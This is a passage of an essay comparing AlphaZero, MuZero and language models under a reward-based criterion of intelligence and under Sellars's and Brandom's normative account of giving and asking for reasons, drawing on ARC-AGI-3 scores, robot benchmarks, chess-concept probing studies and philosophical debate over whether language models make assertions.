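The standard-harness score for GPT-6 Astra comes from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), and the other three scores come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. Under the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it saves. The higher scores for the OpenAI and Google models come from a "provider adapter", which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next. For OpenAI's models, the adapter also compacts long histories.

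Memory made more difference than the amount of reasoning. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than at maximum effort in the standard harness. OpenAI had found a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 7.8% in the official test. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model got past the first level under the official conditions. GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels when its reasoning was retained and its history was compacted.

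ARC Prize replied that it leaves out company-specific settings to compare models fairly, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. That is a good reason when comparing companies, but under the reward-based criterion an agent may use everything that has happened to it, including its own earlier thoughts. The adapter scores therefore fit that criterion better (inferred). The choice also affects the ranking, since Claude Fable 5.2 is ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra in the standard harness but behind it in the listed scores.

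GPT-6 Astra also used fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of levels. ARC Prize reports that the model turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and invented its own shorthand to keep track of the state of play. It learned from experience within a single game, while its weights stayed frozen.

MuZero's learning algorithm would probably score close to zero (inferred). It starts with random weights, so it would play more or less at random, and random play almost never finishes a level beyond the easy opening ones. The Foundation stops a run after five times the median human's number of actions on a level, so MuZero would run out of actions before it had any reward to learn from. The language model has the advantage of everything it learned in training, which the criterion doesn't penalise.

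The results don't cover language models in general. Inkling 2 Small, released in November 2026, scored 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1 but 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. ARC-AGI-1 is an older set of static puzzles in which the player works out a rule from a few examples.

There are also two reasons not to treat even a perfect score as a measure of universal intelligence. First, the designers built the games around things people understand early in life, such as objects, basic geometry and gravity, whereas an environment drawn at random from all short programs would usually contain nothing like an object. Second, the models may have been trained on similar games. The Foundation suspects this happened with the two earlier versions of the test, because Gemini 3 used the correct colour code for the puzzles without being given it. The private games differ from the public ones to make such training less useful, but it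 may still help.

### Chess and video games

In chess, a system built for the game still beats one built for language, at least in one recent case. Queen, a 4-billion-parameter model from Princeton, plays chess and explains its moves. It combines a network from the chess engine Leela Chess Zero, which processes the position, with a small language model that turns the result into a move and an explanation. Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026) reports that the engine's network alone rates 2987, Queen rates 2697, and the language model without the network rates 514 and lost all 32 of its games.

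A 290-point Elo gap means the engine's network should take about 84% of the points against Queen. So adding a language model to the network made it a weaker player, though it can now talk about its moves. The 514 rating belongs to a small model, so it doesn't show how well GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 would play.

OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol has beaten Pokémon FireRed, a role-playing game that takes a person many hours. This isn't directly comparable with MuZero's Atari results, which measure points scored rather than finishing a game once. FireRed also has many written guides, so a model can know a good deal about the game before playing it.

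On static puzzles, the language models outscore at least one specialist. Faisal reports that a 76-million-parameter network trained from scratch scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2, the successor to ARC-AGI-1. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) reports 87.22% on the same leaderboard for a system built on an open language model. The language model is more than 2,000 times larger, so the comparison is weak evidence of which approach is more efficient.

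### Robots

Controlling a robot is a harder test because it requires precise movement as well as a good plan. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) gave language models control of a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, two three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. The ten tasks included playing a melody on a toy piano, carrying a box to a shelf and watering plants. For each task, the model had five practice episodes, from which it could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then faced ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts.

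GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 test episodes, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. Astra had perfect scores at playing the piano, adding numbers on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. Loading a dishwasher was much harder. The models together got only five dishes into the rack in 90 episodes, and none got any laundry into the washing machine. Another task was to play a checkmate in one move on a realistic chessboard. AlphaZero's network could find the move instantly but couldn't carry it out.

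The same company also tests models on physical robot arms, where the gap is smaller. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives scores of 79 for GPT-6.2 Astra, 78 for GPT-6.2 Sol and 75 for Claude Fable 5.2.

Language models now rank first and second in the index described in Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), ahead of every architecture designed for robot control. This is the reverse of the Queen result and the best evidence here that language models have broad abilities, since the same models also write software and prove theorems. But performance is still low. On five benchmarks that Playground has followed since January 2025, the best system completes only 43% of the tasks reliably, meaning at least 80% of the time.

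How the model is connected to the robot matters as much as memory did in ARC-AGI-3. In earlier tests, Anthropic found that language models mostly failed when they had to control the robot's joints directly. They could complete real tasks when they supervised a controller already trained to move the robot, though some of the skill then came from the controller.

### Whether a model earns a score it gets with tools

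A language model could play superb chess by sending every position to Stockfish and copying the reply. Whether the model itself earns the score depends on whether the engine counts as part of the agent or part of the environment, and Legg and Hutter's formula allows either. If the engine is part of the agent, the score belongs to the model and the engine together. If it is part of the environment, the model earns the reward itself, but for playing chess with access to an engine, which is much easier than playing without one.

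Bennett (2025) argues in *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* that this problem affects every such score. An agent's success depends on its software, the hardware that runs it and the environment, which determines what counts as success. Changing the hardware or environment can change the result, so he thinks it is pointless to credit the software alone.

This is right, and it also applies to AlphaZero, whose match results belong to a network combined with a hand-written search procedure. But tools differ in how much they add to a model's score under the reward-based criterion. A chess engine adds hardly anything, for the same reason that Deep Blue ranks low. A tool that lets the model write and run any program could improve its results in many environments. These last two claims are inferred.

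A model's score also depends on who wrote the harness it uses. The ARC Prize Foundation tested Claude Opus 4.6 with a harness that researchers had designed while looking at a few of the public games. The model's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another game. The Foundation concludes that scores obtained with such harnesses measure the intelligence of the people who built them, and leaves these scores off its official leaderboard.

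A model can instead write its own program after it starts playing a game. People still design this way of working, but the knowledge of each game comes from the model's own play. ARC Prize gave a prize in mid-2026 to a small open model that plays by writing and running Python. In Frieder's system, the agents test guesses about the rules with short runs of actions and save the confirmed rules, the rejected ones and useful scripts to files. The system scored 75.56% on the competition's public ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard, without training any weights on the test games.

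The same reasoning applies to a language model that trains its own game player. Suppose it works out the rules of an unknown board game, writes a simulator, and trains a small AlphaZero in it. The language model's weights stay frozen, but the agent as a whole now contains a network that learns. The agent deserves the credit because nobody gave it a player for that game. The formula would count only its moves in the real environment against it, not its practice in the simulator (inferred).

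### Silver and Sutton's objection

Some leading reinforcement learning researchers think language models are the wrong kind of system, however well they score. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, the first author of the AlphaZero paper, and Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argue that learning from human data can't take a system far beyond what humans know. They want agents to learn from one continuous stream of experience over months or years, instead of in short conversations. They also want rewards to come from the environment, because someone who only reads two cake recipes doesn't find out which cake tastes better.

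Sutton went further in a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that a language model predicts what a person would say, not what will happen. He also denied that next-token prediction is a real goal, because it doesn't aim to change anything in the world. Without a goal, he argued, no action is better or worse than another, so the model has nothing to learn from while it is in use.

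Patel replied that reinforcement learning does give models a goal, such as solving a maths problem correctly, and that imitating people first gives this training a useful starting point. He also suggested that in-context learning is a form of learning from experience. Sutton was not persuaded by the maths example, because working out the consequences of known rules is different from discovering how an unfamiliar world behaves.

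ARC-AGI-3 is a good test of that last point, and its results a year later support Patel. The model has to discover the rules by acting, and the best models need fewer actions to do this than most people. Bennett had also predicted in 2025 that systems like GPT-4, which depend on scale, would always struggle with novelty. The newer models are also trained with a lot of reinforcement learning, so the results don't prove that imitation alone is enough, and they fit Silver and Sutton's view that reward matters.

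The complaint about goals does not affect a score under the reward-based criterion, because the environment supplies the reward and the score does not depend on whether the agent wants it.

The complaint about lasting learning is stronger, because whatever the model worked out during a game is lost when the game ends unless the harness saves it in a file, as in the robot test. MuZero's algorithm stores what it learns in its weights and can keep improving over millions of moves. An agent that relies on its context has to compress a history that long into a limited space, and may discard something it needs later.

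### Where language models would rank (inferred)

A current model such as GPT-6.2 Astra should rank far above any frozen game network under the reward-based criterion because, unlike the chess network, it can read the rewards and change what it does.

A language model should probably also rank above the table learner and MuZero's algorithm, mainly because slow learning greatly lowers an agent's score under the formula. It could understand the Two Coins Game from the first few tosses.

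The ranking is less certain in very long environments. An episode as long as AIQ's 100,000 steps would give the simple learners time to catch up and could fill a model's context window. A greedy model could spend nearly all of those steps on the wrong action. The published game results don't resolve this, because they come from environments that people designed to be interesting, while the formula gives most of its weight to uninteresting ones.

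## Intelligence as giving and asking for reasons, and where it places game-playing agents

The philosophers behind the normative criterion begin by asking whether an agent understands what it is doing, a question the reward-based criterion does not require. To address this question, they distinguish between doing what a rule requires and doing it because the rule requires it. Chess is one of their earliest examples.

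### Conforming to a rule and obeying it

In "Some Reflections on Language Games" (1954), Wilfrid Sellars starts from a puzzle about learning a first language. If learning a language means learning to obey its rules, then a child would have to understand those rules, which are sentences, before being able to speak. That would take another language with rules of its own, which would raise the same problem.

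One way to avoid this problem is to require only that the child conform to the rules, which means doing what they require without knowing about them, but this standard is too low. Even a toddler who happens to push a knight from g1 to f3 conforms to the rules of chess. To obey the rules, a player has to move the knight this way because of them. For Sellars, obeying therefore involves both chess itself and a second game in which people state the rules of chess and use them to criticise moves.

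Sellars also describes something in between, which he calls pattern-governed behaviour. A honeybee back from a clover field makes turns and wiggles that lead other bees to the food. The bee has no plan of the whole dance, but the wiggles aren't accidental, because evolution favoured bees whose wiggles formed this pattern. A child's first words are similar. Adults who know the rules shape the child's speech through praise and correction, and only later does the child learn to say what is correct and why. This resolves the puzzle, since the child can start speaking without first understanding a rule.

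AlphaZero's moves belong in this middle category (inferred). Training favoured moves that fitted into winning patterns, so they are not accidental. MuZero is even more like the bee. Its search has no list of legal moves beyond the current position, and Schrittwieser and colleagues explain that the network quickly learns not to predict moves that never occur in its training games. For example, the search avoids moving a knight like a bishop only because no knight moved that way in training.

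### Commitment, entitlement and scorekeeping

Robert Brandom, Sellars's colleague at the University of Pittsburgh, developed these ideas into a theory of language in *Making It Explicit* (1994) and the shorter *Articulating Reasons* (2000). He asks what separates a person who reports that something is red from a parrot that squawks "That's red" whenever it sees something red. The two may respond to the same objects with the same words.

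Brandom answers that the person can use the report in reasoning. The person can infer that a red thing is coloured and isn't green all over, and can see why a red lamp in the room would be a reason to doubt the report. The parrot can't use its squawk this way. On this view, called inferentialism, a claim's meaning lies in what it follows from, what follows from it and what it rules out. This implies that nobody can have just one concept, because understanding "red" requires understanding several others.

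Commitment is the responsibility a speaker takes on by making a claim. It covers the claim and whatever follows from it, including consequences the speaker hasn't noticed. Entitlement is the right to make the claim, which a speaker can earn by looking, by arguing or by relying on someone trustworthy. In Brandom's account, people often have entitlement by default and lose it only when someone raises a good objection, because otherwise demands for justification would never end.

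Chess players use all of this when they go over a finished game. Suppose White says, "I was winning once I took the pawn on b7." White is now committed to the claim that Black had no good reply, even without having thought about it. Black then points out that the queen on b7 could no longer defend White's king. White loses the entitlement to the claim until someone finds an answer.

Each player also keeps track of what both of them have said and what follows from it. Brandom calls this scorekeeping, an idea he adapted from the philosopher David Lewis. The two scores can differ, as when Black holds White to a consequence that White hasn't seen yet, or White thinks that Black's objection fails.

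The case for this test of intelligence rests on what it means to understand something. A student can copy out a correct proof and get full marks, but an examiner who asks why the third step holds will soon find out whether the student understands it. For Legg and Hutter, the oral exam would be just one more environment. A defender of the normative criterion can accept this and point out that the examiner's marks, which are the reward here, mean something only if the examiner can already tell a good reason from a bad one.

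Another argument, from generality, is that defending even one claim thoroughly can require knowledge of many subjects, because objections can come from anywhere. An engineer who says that a bridge will hold may have to answer questions about steel, wind, arithmetic and whether last year's inspector was honest. By contrast, a player can master a chess position without knowing about anything else.

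### Revising one's own norms and ends

Brandom's theory explains what it takes to think and speak at all. Reza Negarestani and Peter Wolfendale turn it into an account of general intelligence by adding the ability to revise one's own standards and goals.

Negarestani's essay "The Labor of the Inhuman" (2014) starts from the fact that people can't foresee everything their commitments imply. Someone who takes a commitment seriously has to keep working out its consequences, some of which will count against what they believed at the start. Negarestani applies this to the idea of being human, arguing that anyone committed to that idea has to be ready to revise the current picture of what humans are.

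*Intelligence and Spirit* (2018) extends the argument to artificial minds through a long thought experiment. Negarestani imagines building an agent in stages, from basic perception up to conversation with others who can correct it. The agent at the highest stage can ask what it ought to think and become, and can change itself in light of the answer, which is what Negarestani means by intelligence proper.

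In *The Revenge of Reason*, Wolfendale similarly connects general intelligence with autonomy, the ability to choose and revise one's own ends. An agent with a fixed goal can keep getting better at achieving it, but it can never consider whether the goal is worth achieving. On this view, such an agent isn't fully general, however many tasks it can do.

This is the most disputed part of the criterion. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in "The Superintelligent Will" (2012) that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. On his view, an agent could be brilliant without ever questioning its goal. The disagreement is partly about the word "intelligence". Bostrom uses it for skill at choosing means, while Negarestani and Wolfendale think this covers only part of what reason does.

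### The five conditions

The following five conditions are inferred from these philosophers' texts, none of which provides a checklist. The examples come from the two players going over their game.

1. Making claims that have consequences. If White says that taking the pawn wins, White can't also say that Black had an easy draw.
2. Answering when asked why. Asked why the rook belongs on d1, White says that the d-file is the only open one, which Black can then dispute.
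3. Tracking commitments. Black remembers that White called the same endgame drawn ten minutes ago and asks which of the two claims White still holds.
4. Withdrawing what is refuted. Black shows a forced checkmate, and White stops saying that the position was won.
5. Revising one's own norms and ends. White gives up the rule "never trade the queen for two lesser pieces", or decides that interesting games matter more than rating points.

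The first four come mainly from Sellars and Brandom, while Negarestani and Wolfendale make the fifth central. People can meet any of them to varying degrees. A five-year-old, for example, can answer some questions with reasons but answers others by just saying "because".

### AlphaZero and MuZero under each condition (inferred)

The best candidate for a claim in AlphaZero is the value v. If the network outputs 0.8 for a position, a person can read this as "White will probably win". The search also favours moves that lead to such positions. But giving a position one value doesn't rule out giving a conflicting value to another. The network might output 0.8 for one position and 0.1 for the position reached two moves later with best play. A commentator who made both assessments would have to give one up, whereas AlphaZero's search includes both numbers in an average. MuZero's values work the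 same way.

Neither program can be asked "why?", because its input has no place for a question. But the search leaves a record of the lines of play it examined, which people can read as an answer.

Tracking commitments requires keeping a separate account of what each person is committed to. In AlphaZero's search, one network evaluates the position for both sides, so the search cannot represent an opponent who wrongly believes that a rook is safe. Human players set traps by thinking about this kind of mistake. MuZero also uses one network for both players in board games.

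Of the conditions, both programs come closest to meeting the one that requires withdrawing what has been refuted. A move may get most of the early simulations until the search finds a strong reply, which chess players call a refutation, and turns to other moves. Training also corrects the network. But only moves and results can trigger these corrections, so a sound objection that nobody plays out on the board has no effect. A frozen network also makes the same first guess the next time the position comes up, whereas the learning algorithm can revise that guess.

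The learning algorithm can change every weight in the network, but it can't change the goal set by its loss function, which for AlphaZero is winning. A chess teacher who keeps beating a six-year-old may realise that winning isn't the purpose of the lesson, whereas AlphaZero would keep playing to win. MuZero likewise has no way to reject the rewards it gets from its environment.

AlphaZero has contributed to a debate about changing the rules of chess. For "Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero" (2020), Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues trained it on nine altered versions of the game, including one without castling. The former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, a co-author, had argued for that version because he wanted more original play. AlphaZero showed what good play looks like under each set of rules, but the reasons for changing the rules came from Kramnik and his colleagues.

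Under the normative criterion, AlphaZero and MuZero rank at the bottom. Deep Blue and a program that plays terrible chess rank there too, because none of the conditions measures strength of play.

### Whether AlphaZero plays chess at all

In "Truth and Rule-Following", from his book *Having Thought* (1998), the American philosopher John Haugeland argues that playing chess takes more than skill at making moves. A player must also be able to tell whether what happens on the board obeys the rules, and must be committed to those rules. If the opponent's rook jumps over a pawn, the player objects. If the pieces keep sliding around by themselves and nobody can stop them, the player eventually concludes that this isn't a game of chess.

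AlphaZero has the first skill to an extraordinary degree and lacks the second (inferred). If someone removed White's king from the input, the network would still output move probabilities and a value. The surrounding software can reject an illegal move, but it does so mechanically, and the people who wrote it are the ones who insist on the rules. Haugeland complained in a 1979 essay that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers don't "give a damn".

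Lyre (2019), in *Does AlphaGo actually play Go?*, finds that the answer depends on the theory of meaning. On one theory, a piece gets its meaning from its role in the game. A knight is defined by how it moves and captures, and it doesn't refer to anything outside chess the way the word "tree" refers to trees. On this view, a network that has learned these roles has everything it needs for the game. This favours AlphaGo, and the same reasoning applies to its successor, AlphaZero.

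The other answer comes from Ludwig Wittgenstein, who imagined a god creating an exact copy of part of England that exists for only two minutes. Someone in the copy is writing exactly what an English mathematician would write during a calculation. Lyre takes Wittgenstein to mean that this person isn't calculating, because there is no practice of mathematics around them. By the same reasoning, AlphaGo doesn't play Go, because it doesn't take part in the shared public practice that makes Go a game. Lyre calls Wittgenstein's position radical and controversial, and assumes that for practical purposes a machine can know rules.

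The comparison with the two-minute mathematician is also a bit unfair to AlphaGo. People wrote down the rules it used, and when it beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, everyone involved treated its moves as moves in Go. But a move can count in a game even if the player isn't expected to give reasons for it. If a small child moves the pieces as a parent whispers instructions, the moves count, but only the parent can explain them. AlphaZero has no such parent who knows why its move is good. Lyre says that a system able to explain or justify its own actions would be at a new level, which is close to the condition about answering why.

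### Human chess concepts inside AlphaZero

The low ranking would be less convincing if AlphaZero contained the concepts that players use in their explanations. *AlphaGo knows how to play Go extremely well now, or does it?* (2017), a blog post from the university project Responsible Intelligent Systems, describes AlphaGo's knowledge as entirely implicit and extractable only by playing against the machine. Later research on AlphaZero has shown that this was too pessimistic.

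McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, used linear probes to look for human concepts in AlphaZero's network. A probe is a simple formula that uses the activity in one layer of the network to predict something about the position, such as whether the player to move is in check. If the predictions are also accurate on new positions, that layer contains the information in a form that is easy to read out. The concepts included parts of Stockfish's handmade evaluation and 116 concepts that the researchers programmed themselves, such as whether a player has both bishops. They trained each probe on up to 100,000 positions from human games and tested it on another 30,000.

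AlphaZero never saw a human game in training, but probes found many of the concepts in its network. In many cases, the probes did poorly until about step 32,000 of the million training steps and then improved quickly. The same probes did badly on the raw input and on an untrained network, so training made the information readable.

Some human chess concepts clearly affected AlphaZero's evaluation of positions. McGrath and colleagues tried to predict the network's value output from the differences between the two sides' numbers of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. After 128,000 training steps, the weights that worked best were close to the piece values in beginners' books. The number of pieces mattered first, and king safety and mobility became important later. Kramnik, who also worked on the study, saw a similar order in games between versions from different stages of training, before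 seeing the other results. The version from step 16,000 valued pieces only crudely and lost all 100 games to the version from step 32,000.

This puts AlphaZero well ahead of the parrot (inferred). The parrot's squawk leads to nothing else, but AlphaZero's information about material helps determine its evaluation and therefore its moves. That is at least part of what inferentialists mean by having a concept.

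A successful probe doesn't prove that the network uses the information the probe finds. A probe could read Stockfish's "imbalance" term from AlphaZero's early layers but not from the last one, and the term had almost no influence on AlphaZero's value estimate. McGrath and colleagues stress that their method finds correlations and leaves most of the later layers unexplained. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) found a similar decline in a different chess network with 270 million parameters. Its early layers encoded human concepts with up to 85% accuracy, compared with 50% to 65% in the deeper layers. The link between a network's activity and the word "check" also comes from the probe, which people trained.

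Another result from McGrath and colleagues shows what AlphaZero lacks even if it has the concepts. In the Ruy Lopez opening, Black's two main choices on the third move are a knight move called the Berlin defence and a one-square pawn move. Many experts now consider them equally good. The final network gave the Berlin a probability of about 90% in two of four training runs, and gave the pawn move between 86% and 89% in the other two.

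Two people with such opposite preferences could discuss their reasons. Top players considered the Berlin slightly worse until Kramnik championed it and others worked out how good it was. The four networks can't compare their reasons for preferring one move or the other. They can only play each other, and if the two moves are equally good, the games won't resolve the disagreement (inferred).

### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

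McGrath and colleagues could find only concepts that people already had. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts that were new to people and tried to teach them to some of the world's best players.

They began with positions where two strong versions of AlphaZero preferred different moves, since these were likely to involve something the program had learned late. In each position, they compared the line of play the search chose with lines it rated worse. They then looked for a direction in the network's activity that was consistently stronger along the chosen line than along the others, or consistently weaker if the plan was to avoid something. They call such a direction a concept. A concept's prototypes are other positions in which the same direction separates the good line from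 the bad one.

Schut and colleagues tested whether each candidate could be taught to an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in the prototype positions. This test eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They then removed 27.1% of the remainder because AlphaZero's games did not explain them better than human games did. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes for the remaining candidates, the earlier version reached a level that would have taken between 10,000 and 250,000 steps of ordinary self-play.

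The human students were four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles. Each first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They then saw AlphaZero's preferred lines for those puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

All four improved. One went from 0 to 5 correct answers out of 12, another from 4 to 7, and a third from 3 to 5. The fourth started with 6 correct answers out of 16 and gained about 6 percentage points. Performance rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2.

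These numbers are small, and Schut and colleagues present them as a proof of concept. The puzzles may have differed in difficulty, or the grandmasters may just have learned to look for stranger moves. The results are still good evidence that AlphaZero contains knowledge that the best human players lack and can partly learn.

### Who gives the reasons

In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed the bishop to e3, a natural square, while AlphaZero put it on g5. When Black attacks the bishop by moving a pawn to h6, it retreats to e3 anyway, but the pawn move weakens the position of Black's king. A few moves later, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and stand better, a sacrifice that would lose if the pawn were still on its original square.

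That is an excellent answer to the question "why g5?", but Schut and colleagues wrote it, and they warn that their descriptions may miss some of the depth of these ideas. Their method produces a direction in the network and a set of example positions, without describing the concept in words. The grandmasters saw no labels for the concepts either, and worked out what AlphaZero's moves were for by looking at them. One explained that a quiet queen move in another puzzle stopped a knight from reaching e4 and protected a pawn.

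A defender of AlphaZero could object that chess players often justify a move by showing a line of play, and AlphaZero's search constantly produces such lines. Someone who wonders what is wrong with e3 can set up the position after it and let the program find Black's best reply. A line that ends in forced checkmate is a complete justification.

This objection does show that AlphaZero can supply what a reason needs, but the person decides which alternative to ask about, whether the line answers the question and when to stop asking. Brandom's account of reliable instruments fits this case well. Someone who reads a thermometer and says the room is warm relies on the thermometer, but the claim is their own, and they have to withdraw it if the thermometer is broken. A coach who recommends g5 because AlphaZero plays it is in the same position (inferred).

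*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, suggests letting people query AlphaZero interactively. It also says that people and machines need a common language; the puzzles only work around the lack of one. If AlphaZero could answer follow-up questions and remember its answers, it would begin to meet the conditions it now fails.

AlphaZero's play responds to reasons, even though the program doesn't give them. The weakness on h6 is a reason for the queen sacrifice, and AlphaZero prefers a line that creates this weakness first. Anyone who thinks responding to reasons in this way is enough for intelligence should rank AlphaZero much higher. The normative criterion also requires the agent to be able to treat the weakness as a reason, by citing it, defending it and dropping it if it turns out not to matter.

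### Whether the criterion only detects a lack of language

AlphaZero would need more than speech to meet these conditions. The parrot produces the right words and still fails. If AlphaZero were connected to a loudspeaker that announced "strong move" whenever v rose above 0.5, it would have speech but would fail the same conditions as before.

Giving and asking for reasons doesn't require spoken words either. Two players without a common language can go over a game by moving the pieces. One shows an attack, the other shows a defence, and the first nods and puts the pieces back. They have made claims, challenged them and withdrawn one. Two programs could in principle do the same if each kept a record of the other's claims and gave up lines that the other had refuted. AlphaZero's self-play involves no such exchange, because its moves only continue the game.

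Inferentialists would probably call the players' exchange of moves a simple language, and to that extent the charge is right. If language is just a practice of giving and asking for reasons, then failing the criterion is nearly the same as lacking language. The criterion is still informative because it specifies which abilities are missing, and someone could add them one at a time and check.

The more serious problem is that the criterion barely distinguishes between agents that don't give reasons. It puts a rat, a crow that bends a wire into a hook, AlphaZero and a thermostat at or near the bottom, although they differ enormously in what they can learn and do. Sellars's concept of pattern-governed behaviour distinguishes a bee's behaviour from behaviour that fits a pattern by accident, but it doesn't provide a way to rank a bee against a crow.

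## Whether language models take part in giving and asking for reasons

Unlike AlphaZero, a language model can take the question "why?" as input. If a chess player asks Claude why the bishop belongs on g5, Claude can describe the weakness that a pawn move to h6 would create. If the player objects that the line loses a piece, Claude can defend the move or take it back. This looks like most of what the normative criterion requires.

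Philosophers disagree about whether language models make any claims when they produce text that reads like giving and asking for reasons, though few deny that models produce such text. Some say that models take no part in the practice of giving and asking for reasons, some say that they take part in a limited way, and a few say that they take part fully. Much of the dispute is about what it takes to be answerable for a claim.

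### The case for placing models outside

Sambrotta (2026), in *Commentary on "LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons"*, defends and extends an article that denies that language models understand language. The argument relies on Wittgenstein's distinction, developed by Brandom, between following a rule and merely acting in accordance with it, which resembles Sellars's distinction between obeying and conforming. It goes roughly like this:

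1. Claims get their meaning from a practice in which speakers treat one another as committed and entitled.
2. To take part, a speaker has to respond to the norms of inference as norms, which is more than producing sentences that fit them.
3. Training gives a model statistical patterns about which words tend to follow which.
4. Statistical patterns are a different kind of thing from norms of inference, however detailed they become.
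5. A model therefore simulates assertion without asserting anything.

Step 3 is weaker for current models than for earlier ones. Sambrotta argues that fine-tuning and human feedback still teach only statistical norms. But much of the newer training rewards an answer for passing a check, such as a unit test, and this standard of correctness doesn't depend on which words usually occur together. Sambrotta could still answer that only the developers, not the model, treat an answer that passes as correct.

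The comparison with children is also not clear-cut. Sambrotta argues that adults who correct a child hold the child answerable for what it said, while training only calibrates a model. But in Sellars's account, a child's speech is pattern-governed at first, and adults shape it through praise and correction. If the adults' attitude distinguishes this from training a model, then the difference may at first lie mostly in the adults.

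Anyone who denies that models make assertions has to explain what their sentences are instead. A model might speak on someone's behalf, as a press officer speaks for a minister, but Sambrotta objects that usually no particular person backs the sentence. It might make half-formed assertions, as a toddler does, but Sambrotta thinks that saying so already credits the model with some grasp of the relevant norms. In *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, Mallory proposes that people make believe that someone has asserted the text. Sambrotta builds on this and calls the outputs "degenerate speech acts", which have the form of assertions but commit nobody.

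Another argument for the same verdict is that language models don't speak, because speaking is a kind of action, actions require intentions, and models have none. Supporters sometimes say that a chess teacher can recommend a bad move by accident, or on purpose to see whether the pupil notices, whereas a model that recommends a bad move has only malfunctioned. In *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* (2025), Hattiangadi and Schoubye go further and argue that a model's sentences have no meaning without the right intentions, although readers can still get true beliefs from them.

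The argument from intentions sets a different test from the normative criterion, because Brandom explains meaning through commitments rather than starting from a speaker's private intentions. That test may also exclude too much. Leighton (2026), in *Do LLMs Speak?*, points out that these intentions are elaborate in the philosopher Paul Grice's classic account. A speaker must intend the listener to believe something, and to believe it partly because the listener recognises that intention. A two-year-old who points at a cookie and says "want" intends nothing so complicated, but still communicates.

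### Scorekeeping on one side only

Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, reaches the same conclusion without relying on what happens inside the network. Suppose a model writes that a museum is open on Mondays, and a traveller passes this on to a friend. The traveller and the friend decide whether the sentence is correct by checking the door or the museum's website. If the door is locked, the traveller owes the friend an apology. If nobody had read the sentence, it would never have counted as a claim.

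Fenoglio holds that in every exchange between a person and a language model, the model's text sets off scorekeeping in the person, who works out what follows from it and whether to accept it. The model keeps no score and holds no commitments. This is also true of more capable models, although their fluency makes people more likely to forget it.

Fenoglio calls the test for having commitments "positional". A speaker passes by holding a position in a practice where others can challenge and sanction the speaker, and where the speaker bears the consequences of losing an entitlement. Fenoglio accepts that no behaviour can satisfy the test. Some experiments suggest that models can report on their own internal states to a limited extent, but for Fenoglio even a perfectly reliable report wouldn't be a commitment. A richer internal model of the world wouldn't help either. Fenoglio leaves open whether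 future institutions could give artificial systems the required position.

This avoids the problem with Sambrotta's third step, because it doesn't depend on how developers train models. The claim that people do all the scorekeeping is harder to defend. If a user calls an endgame drawn and later says White is winning it, a model can point out the conflict and ask which the user means. That looks like tracking someone else's commitments. Fenoglio would reply that the model's remark has standing only if the user takes it up. But a human opponent's remark can also go unheard or ignored, so the need for uptake doesn't by itself separate models from people. That requires the further premise that a model can't be held to account.

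### The case for placing models partly inside

Peter Wolfendale, who considers revising one's own ends central to general intelligence, doesn't think current models have beliefs or intentions, but he also rejects the view that their outputs are meaningless. Belshaw's *LLMs are "in the game, even if they're not strictly playing it"* summarises and quotes a post on this from Wolfendale's blog, Deontologistics.

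Part of the argument concerns how words connect to the world. Most people have never observed black holes but can talk about them because they belong to a community that includes astronomers. A model trained on that community's writing might pick up some of the same content. Wolfendale also compares a model's outputs to rumours. A rumour may have no single author who meant it, yet people can interpret it, doubt it and trace where it came from.

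The comparison between language models and rumours fits a paragraph that people copy from one website to another better than it fits a conversation, because a user, unlike with a rumour, can ask a model for its evidence and may get a good reply. People can be asked for reasons and have their views reshaped by the exchange, and Wolfendale thinks current models still fall short of this.

His Aeon essay *Geist in the machine* (2026) describes more fully what language models lack. He argues that people can choose their own ends and justify those choices to others, and that they hold one another to account. Language models don't reliably track whether what they write is true or consistent, and they don't go on learning as people do. He thinks models that reason in intermediate steps are an important advance, because language is how people think about their own thinking. But he doesn't expect this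 progress to produce autonomy by itself. Until someone builds systems that have it, he sees a danger in handing decisions to agents that are "fallible yet not responsible".

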